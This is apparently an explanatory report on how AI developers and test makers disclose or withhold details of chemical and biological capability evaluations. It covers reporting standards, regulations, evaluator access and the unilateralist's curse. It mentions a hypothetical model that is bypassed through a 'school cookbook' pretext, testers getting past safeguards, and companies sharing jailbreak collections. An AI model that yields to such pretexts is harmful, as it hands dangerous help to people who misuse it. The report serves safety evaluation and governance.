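Eight of the 18 categories, including the models tested, the example tasks and the main findings, can change tier depending on the result. According to the footnotes, a developer may also want to be vaguer than usual about the branch of biology and the participants if the results are worrying.

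Suppose a developer has a private sourdough test of 200 questions about rescuing a failing starter. Beginners with a baking manual score 40%, and professional bakers score 60%. The table shows one reasonable way to apply the Forum's advice in two cases. In the first, the developer's new model scores 24%. In the second, it scores 85%, and the testers also discover that it never refuses a user who claims to be writing a school cookbook.

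| Information | If the model scores 24% | If the model scores 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of questions | Public | Public |
| Human scores | Public | Public |
| Topic | "Baking, mainly starters" | "Baking" |
| Example question | Public, with a few words removed | Public with more removed, or trusted networks only |
| Result | "24%, well below beginners" | "High risk", with details for trusted networks |
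| Techniques for improving the model's performance | Hours of work public, details for trusted networks | The same, or private |
| Full account of how a secret baker might use the model | Trusted networks | Trusted networks, or private if the harm could be very great |
| The cookbook trick | Nothing to report | Private until the developer fixes it, or for a set time such as 12 months |
| All 200 questions | Private | Private |

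The Forum's advice is unclear about whether to name the model that scored 85%. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem, but elsewhere it advises against publishing which model has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase the risk. Both recommendations apply to a released model with an unfixed weakness.

The Forum's experts disagreed about how much developers should disclose about elicitation, the techniques testers use to improve a model's performance, such as better instructions, extra tools and further training. Many wanted developers to publish these techniques, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. They compromised by having developers publish general information, such as the hours spent on elicitation. Disclosure matters most for the reassuring score, since the model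 may have scored 24% because it knows little about starters or because the testers gave it poor instructions.

Some experts also wanted more openness in every category when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense because a developer that reports no dangerous ability can release the model with fewer restrictions, while one that reports such an ability will usually have to add safeguards and so has little to gain from exaggerating. But the developer of the model that scored 85% will probably claim that its new safeguards work, and outsiders need evidence to check that reassuring claim too.

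### When withholding reveals the result

If a developer publishes more after good results than after bad ones, readers can learn something about a result from what is missing. For example, if 10 of 100 private tests have alarming results, the developer might withhold the exact topic after nine of those and, for commercial reasons, after 27 of the 90 reassuring results. A reader who sees no topic can then work out that the chance of an alarming result is 9 in 36, or 25%, rather than the 10% for all tests. If the developer never withheld the topic after a reassuring result, a missing topic would always mean an alarming result.

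This is less serious than it sounds, because the Forum does not expect developers to hide that a result is alarming. It suggests publishing an overall risk level even when a model has crossed a danger threshold. The main problem is a change in how specific a company's reports are. If a company has named "starters" in its last five reports and writes only "baking" in the sixth, anyone comparing them will guess where the new model is strong.

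Withholding details can still work when a result has many possible explanations. Readers of the bacterial benchmark's trial learned that at least one openly downloadable model had weak safeguards, but the model was unnamed, so they would have had to test the candidates themselves to find out which it was.

A developer can avoid most of this leakage by deciding what to publish before it runs the test. For example, it could always name the broad field and never the narrower topic, or publish certain details twelve months late whatever the result. US intelligence agencies use a similar approach when they refuse to confirm or deny that certain records exist, which works only if they give the same answer when there are no records. But a fixed rule has to be strict enough for the worst result, so it also hides details that would be harmless to publish after any other result.

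### STREAM and attestation

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a more detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a reader of the sourdough report would learn |
|---|---|---|
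| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of secret baker the test is about, and what score would rule out the danger |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote the answer key and who marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers |
| Model performance | 3 | The average and best scores, and how much they varied |
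| Baseline performance | 5 | How human bakers did, and under what conditions |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed that conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed |

For each criterion, a report gets one point for satisfying it, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. Some criteria do not apply to every test, so a multiple-choice test, for instance, needs no description of its graders. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

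To meet the minimum for threat relevance, a report must include at least one question with a sample answer. The developer may black out major parts of both, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In the sourdough report, the question might read: "Explain how to [removed] a starter that has [removed]. Give quantities and timings, and explain how to check that it has worked." Readers can still tell that the answer must be a procedure rather than a fact. For full credit, the developer must also state whether the example is typical, because a developer could otherwise print its easiest or hardest question.

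When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can still get credit through attestation, which means showing the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and including that party's statement in the model report. STREAM gives full credit only for a very detailed account of elicitation, which the Forum would normally keep within trusted networks. Attestation would settle this disagreement, which the Forum left open, because it lets a developer follow both.

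The value of an attestation depends on what the independent party saw and was free to write. Readers learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the sourdough test and support the company's approach." They would learn much more from "We read all 200 questions and ran them on the released model, which scored 26%. The printed example is easier than most. We think the company should have given the model a search tool." Readers also need to know who paid for the review and whether the company could have blocked publication of the review.

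Attestation can also prevent a developer from changing its standards after seeing the result. The developer could tell the institute before the test that only a score below 40% will count as evidence that the model cannot help beginners. If the model then scores 45%, the developer cannot raise the limit to 50% without the institute knowing.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test or a dangerous model. This first version is meant for tests with fixed questions or tasks, and McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice on uplift studies.

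### How model reports compare

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully satisfied by at least one test in one of the reports, and another eight were partly satisfied. None of the reports met the other seven.

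Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they look better than the figures for any single test. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report. No report included an example question, gave full details of elicitation or stated exactly which results would have changed its conclusion.

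Some of the missing details affected how readers would interpret the scores. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, although in one comparison the experts had taken a harder version. The o3 report used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so its readers would have seen no progress. SecureBio later ran the harder version that it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

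All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute the marks before publication. STREAM came out after the reports, so low marks do not mean the companies ignored an agreed standard. Three reports from one spring are also weak evidence about reporting in late 2026, and the researchers thought reports were already becoming more detailed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) lists some elicitation details for Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as results when the model had five attempts at a task.

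Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. As of June 2025, they could find no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

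Most of the public question sets had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Of the three that developers used most, WMDP and a set of general laboratory questions called LAB-Bench were largely saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test was not, though o3 had already scored 44%, about twice the expert virologists' average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg also find high scores hard to interpret. Once most models get them, a developer has to base its judgement on harder tests, which are often private and which outsiders know least about.

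### Whether hazard is an excuse

Developers have good reasons to leave some things out of their reports. Besides protecting hazardous rubrics, they may need to hide how testers got past a model's safeguards, since an attacker could use the same methods. Even a question with words removed reveals a little, and someone could collect such questions from many reports.

These reasons do not explain all the gaps. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's trial of whether Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can go above 100%, and the report did not give the range of possible scores. Publishing the range would help readers understand the threshold but would not help anyone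 make a weapon. The same is true of the number of questions in a test, and of expert scores that the test's makers have already published. The four developers that published nothing could at least have said whether they ran any tests.

Hazard alone also doesn't easily explain the missing example questions. In 2024, OpenAI had printed an example with the sensitive parts removed. The Forum, to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong, recommended this practice in March 2025, yet none of the three reports from that spring followed it. Contamination is also a weak reason not to print a single question.

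None of this shows that developers deliberately use hazard as an excuse. They have a motive, because a thorough report of a worrying result could delay a release or bring more restrictions. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams often write a model report together under severe time pressure, which could also explain a missing sample size or an unclear threshold. Developers may also keep elicitation methods secret for commercial reasons. And if companies were systematically hiding weak results, Anthropic probably would not have published the most evaluations and announced that it could not rule out a serious risk from its model. Ho and Berg criticise Anthropic's reporting but think the company was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards.

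Attestation is a fairer way to judge a developer than guessing at its motives. If a detail is unsafe only to make public, the developer can show it to a government institute at little risk. A developer that says the material is hazardous but refuses to let any independent expert see it has a much weaker case for keeping it private.

### What the rules let developers withhold

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code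 of Practice* (2025).

The Code, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a full model report by the time they release a model. They may redact only what national security laws require them to. In some cases they can send the full report up to 15 business days late, if they provide an interim version at once. The full report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

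Random samples are better evidence than an example the company has picked, but five are too few to find flaws reliably. If 20 of the 200 sourdough questions were badly flawed, five random ones would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time. The AI Office would therefore often need to use its right to ask for more.

The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not list hazardous test questions as a separate reason for removal, but the summary only has to describe the results in general terms, so a company could comply without printing any example questions.

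California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

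A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Readers can then at least see whether the stated reason is public safety or a trade secret. But the duty applies only to information in documents the law requires, and those need only contain summaries, so a developer that leaves example questions out of its summary doesn't have to explain their absence. The law also doesn't require developers to send the unredacted report to the state automatically, as the EU Code does with the AI Office.

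The limits of these exemptions are still uncertain. In a law review post, Martinez writes that a developer with a confidentiality agreement with another company may break the agreement if it removes too little, but risks a penalty under SB 53 if it removes too much. A developer that uses a specialist firm's private test could easily face this problem. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that blacks out a bad result therefore cannot safely describe the model as harmless.

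### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can check a private result only if they have enough access to the model and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get days rather than weeks to test a model. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

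Evaluators also often have only black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access includes all of the internal workings and lets evaluators retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability appears. A company that grants only black-box access can still provide a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its abilities.

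The EU Code requires companies to use qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 15 business days.

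The Code also forbids companies from storing or analysing the questions and answers from an outside evaluator's test without permission, though compliance may be as hard to check as it is with a private contract.

Companies have reason to limit access because an evaluator could leak a way past safeguards, misuse a model that has none, or carry knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and secure reading rooms. They propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. An institute with four days of black-box access could still confirm that a printed question was typical of a private test, but would have little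 basis for confirming that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

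## Who decides, and how shared rules work

Most of the decisions described so far are ones an organisation makes alone. A test maker chooses which items to print, and a developer chooses what to put in its model report. But several organisations may have the same hazardous information, and any one of them can publish it, so keeping it private depends on the rules they share.

In this field, those rules are mostly community norms, which are shared expectations about how people in the field should behave. People follow a norm because they agree with it, or because colleagues would think less of them if they didn't. The table compares norms with other kinds of rules, using the example of the country that fears secret sourdough baking.

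| Kind of rule | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Nobody may publish instructions for reviving a starter | The courts |
| Contract | A laboratory that receives a private baking test promises not to pass it on | The test's owner, by suing |
| One group's policy | Staff at a baking institute need the director's approval to publish | The director, but only over the institute's staff |
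| Community norm | Baking researchers ask a colleague before posting questions about starters | Nobody formally, though colleagues can object or stop sharing their own work |

One kind of rule can become another. For instance, if a funder writes a norm into its grant agreements, the norm becomes a contractual obligation for its grantees.

### The unilateralist's curse

If ten groups know of the same hazardous item, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes it. For *n* groups that each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

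Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that one group can take a harmful action even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Everyone in their model wants the best outcome for all, but may honestly overestimate or underestimate the harm. The group that acts is the one that underestimates it most.

In the model, each group's estimate of the value of release is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a harm about the size of a typical error. One group then has a 16% chance of thinking release would be beneficial, and with four groups there is about a 50% chance that at least one thinks so. If the true value is −3, the chance is only about 1.3% even with ten groups. The curse therefore matters most for borderline items, since groups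 rarely misjudge disastrous ones. But experts' errors may be much larger for new kinds of hazard, which would make such misjudgments more likely.

Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that 24 people may each discover a hazard and keep quiet, but a 25th may spread it. If each of the 25 had a 5% chance of spreading it, there would be a 72% chance that at least one would.

The groups could talk to one another, but they may have to reveal the item to discuss it. Each group could instead require a larger expected benefit before it publishes. In one version of the model, a lone group should publish whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. If two groups could publish, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

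Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to a majority vote or, where a vote is impractical, publishing only if most of the others would probably agree. A test maker can follow the second rule without showing the item to anyone. It works less well if people assume that others share their opinions, but it should still restrain anyone who knows they are unusually optimistic.

### The power to block

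The opposite failure occurs when any one member of a group can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If ten groups must all approve the release of a harmless test, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the test has a 40% chance of staying secret.

The next table compares four ways for the ten groups to decide. It assumes that each group has a 5% chance of misjudging any item and that the groups' mistakes are independent.

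| Who decides | Chance that a hazardous item comes out | Chance that a harmless item stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can publish | 40% | Almost zero |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides for all | 5% | 5% |
| At least six groups must agree to publish | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.01% |
| Any one group can block | Almost zero | 40% |

Majority voting looks far better than the other rules in the table, but only because the groups are nearly always right and make unrelated mistakes. The reviewers in the earlier example each missed 30% of hazardous items, and a majority vote of three still missed 22%. If all ten groups rely on the same threat model and always make the same mistakes, every figure in the table becomes 5%, and voting is no better than letting one group decide.

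One of the two kinds of mistake may also do more harm than the other. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that a group can release withheld information later but can't take back what it has published. This is a good reason to give objectors some power. But withheld material stays secret unless somebody reconsiders it, so a sensible compromise would let a single objection delay publication for, say, six months and require a majority to extend the delay.

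Some people doubt that the curse is a problem at all. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting that history does not clearly support their advice. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably disapproved of the leak.

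Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right balance, whereas modern science already rewards people for being first. The Ellsberg case is a poor argument for publishing hazardous test items, because an employee who learned that a developer had hidden an alarming result could usually reveal the result without revealing the items.

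### Existing rules and who can enforce them

Rules without legal force can have some effect. In 2003, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. No law required this, but editors could enforce it by rejecting papers.

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for discussions of biosecurity, and the May 2024 version is for students on a pandemics course. They advise people not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples, and to consult others before publishing anything, even a blog post. If a conversation becomes risky, a participant can interrupt, suggest a safer example or quietly change the subject.

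Bakerlee and Alexanian stress that the advice is not official policy, and a course leader has little power to enforce it. Funders have much more power, because they can reject applications from people they consider careless. Bakerlee and Alexanian mention that Alexanian does not award grants in this field, which implies that at least one of the other contacts they list does. Students may therefore treat the advice as a condition of future funding even though it isn't one.

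**Conferences.** NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist, according to its *paper information checklist*. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS asks for a "best faith effort" and acknowledges that many papers don't need safeguards.

Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) gave a typical answer for *HelpBench*, their test of how well chatbots advise people on digital privacy and security. They answered "yes" because they had left out unsafe material and reworded the Reddit posts on which they based their questions. This seems adequate for a test of everyday advice, but the checklist would not require an outside expert to check the items in a weapons test either.

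NeurIPS (2026) now also requires dataset submissions to include machine-readable information about how the researchers made the dataset, its limitations and its intended use. This information helps honest users but does not stop an attacker. NeurIPS can refuse to present work that breaks its code of ethics. Under the same code, authors should share what others need to reproduce their results. The makers of a hazardous test may therefore feel pressure both to withhold it and to release it. If NeurIPS rejects their paper, they can still post the dataset online.

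**Preprint servers.** bioRxiv (2022) screens submissions in two stages, the second by volunteer scientists who lead research groups. medRxiv, its counterpart for medicine, screens for material that could endanger the public, which may include dual-use research of concern. Richard Sever, a co-founder of both servers, has said dual-use screening "already happens to an extent", according to the project proposal *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*. Sharma and colleagues criticise bioRxiv and many journals for not meaningfully updating their policies on dual-use research since generative AI became widespread.

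If one preprint server rejects a paper, its author can submit it to another. Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* describes a proposal by two Oxford researchers to prevent this. If one server flagged a paper as potentially concerning, the others could agree not to post it until it passed traditional peer review.

Suppose there are four servers, and each misses 30% of hazardous papers. An author who tries all four has a 76% chance of getting a hazardous paper posted, compared with 30% under the agreement. If each server also wrongly flags 5% of harmless papers, those papers would have to wait for peer review, which is a much milder penalty than a permanent veto. But the agreement would do little about the tests themselves, because servers screen papers, and a test's questions are often in a separate file on another website.

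**Research organisations.** Atanda and colleagues designed RAND's procedure for its biosecurity centre and hope others will adapt it. When proposing a project, its leader fills in a short form that takes less than half an hour. A longer form, which takes about an hour, is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. The leader completes both forms again before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard. The likelihood and severity scores come from the longer form.

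For difficult cases, the centre's leadership can convene a review board with outside experts to advise it, but the leadership makes the final decision. This makes the leadership clearly responsible, but if it wants to publish, it could overrule the board or not convene it at all. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fail. They recommend logging decisions and the reasons for them, so that a later reviewer could at least spot a pattern.

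**AI companies.** In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement is separate from the Forum's advice on public reporting. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the participating companies as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

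Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety and security. Two of these are improving evaluations and developing safer models, which can include generating training data to fix known weaknesses. If a company shares its test prompts, another company could therefore train on very similar data, and their scores would no longer be comparable.

By February 2026 the companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* adds that the agreement had helped the Forum write guidance on how models should respond to dual-use biology and cybersecurity prompts, and on related evaluation datasets. The Forum also planned a trial with companies that weren't members. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*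 found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear.

The Forum's announcements mention no penalty for a company that shares nothing and no power for one company to stop another from publishing. The agreement therefore makes it easier for companies to consult one another but does not remove the unilateralist's curse.

All these rules work best on people who need something from whoever enforces them, such as a grant, a conference place or a job. A researcher with independent money and a personal website needs none of these. But the unilateralist's curse arises among well-meaning people, and some of them would presumably hold back if they knew most of their colleagues opposed publication.

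### Why cybersecurity has different rules

Cybersecurity researchers publish much more of their test material than biosecurity researchers do. Many tests of hacking skill reuse puzzles from public competitions or flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. For these tasks, contamination is often a bigger problem than the danger of publishing them, because the solutions may also be online and a model may have been trained on them.

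Newly discovered software flaws go through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder warns the software's maker before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days for a fix. The deadline pressures makers who might otherwise ignore the problem. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

This system works only if somebody can fix the flaw in time. A 90-day disclosure deadline for a weakness in human immunity would pressure nobody to fix it and would just make it public three months later.

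But some of the weaknesses that biology tests reveal are in software. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Weakness | Who can fix it | How long a fix takes | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a widely used program | The maker, then everyone who installs the update | Often weeks | Tell the maker, then publish after a deadline |
| A chatbot that answers a dangerous question | The developer | Days or weeks | Tell the developer, then publish the finding without the answer |
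| A gap in the screening of DNA orders | Each DNA supplier | Weeks or months, and some suppliers may never act | Tell suppliers and officials, and publish only a general warning |
| A possible pathogen with no vaccine | Vaccine developers and governments | Months at best, often years | Tell the few people who can help |

Bakerlee and Alexanian are unsure about the third case, a published disclosure about DNA screening, but they think it probably did more good than harm.

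The two fields also differ in who gains from disclosure. When a company announces a software flaw, thousands of administrators can protect their systems by installing the update. Hardly anyone can use the details of a new biological threat to protect themselves, and a researcher can share them privately with the few vaccine developers who need them. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, often work against many threats, so knowing about one more may not change anyone's plans.

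These differences justify stricter rules for hazardous biology, but not every difference in custom. Hospitals and factories may run old software for years after a fix comes out, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. More importantly for AI tests, a model trained on published hacking tasks might become better at finding new flaws, even if every flaw in the tasks has already been patched. Testers therefore have a reason to keep their hardest cyber tasks private.

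If a model discovers an unknown software flaw during a test, publishing the transcript discloses the flaw, so the software's maker should hear about it first.

Some biology testers could be more open by borrowing disclosure practices from cybersecurity. For example, once a developer has fixed a gap in its safeguards, the tester could publish the date it reported the gap, the general kind of request involved and how long the fix took. Outsiders could then compare how quickly different developers respond.

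### The case against unwritten rules

Unwritten rules are especially hard on newcomers. Experienced people disagree about what is too hazardous to discuss, so newcomers cannot learn the rules by watching them. Asking is also difficult, because a clear question may reveal the hazard. The safest career choice for newcomers is to work on ideas that senior people already approve of, so the field may miss new defences.

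Secrecy can also shield weak reasoning from challenge. Suppose a biosecurity expert urges a government to buy high-quality respirators for 80 million people at $500 each. An official asks why ordinary masks would not be enough, and the expert replies that explaining would create an information hazard. The expert may be right, but the official would have good reason not to spend $40 billion on an argument that nobody outside a small circle has checked. The problem is worse in a field with few funders, where a critic may need a grant from the person whose reasoning is in doubt.

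Publishing a detailed list of forbidden topics is dangerous because it tells an attacker where to look, but publishing general criteria or examples of safe topics is not. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance lists topics that they and some experienced colleagues consider generally safe, points readers to arguments for being less cautious, and offers an anonymous way to ask for help. A student who reads it won't know exactly where the limit is, but will know of plenty of topics to discuss without fear of crossing it.

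Another reply to the charge of weak reasoning is that a few trusted experts can check the reasoning in private, but this works only if they are free to disagree. A board like RAND's is better than an informal chat among friends, particularly if its members do not depend on the same funder. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions consider publishing anonymised summaries of past cases. These would show newcomers how experts apply the rules and let critics see how often reviewers restrict publication.

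Organisations also keep some information secret for reasons unrelated to hazard, such as protecting relations with donors, avoiding bad publicity or saving the time it takes to explain themselves. They could share more of that information without helping an attacker.

The critics therefore have a strong case against unwritten rules but a weaker one against withholding hazardous details. In the respirator example, the expert could publish the cost estimate, name the general kind of threat, and let a government scientist with no stake in the proposal examine the rest.
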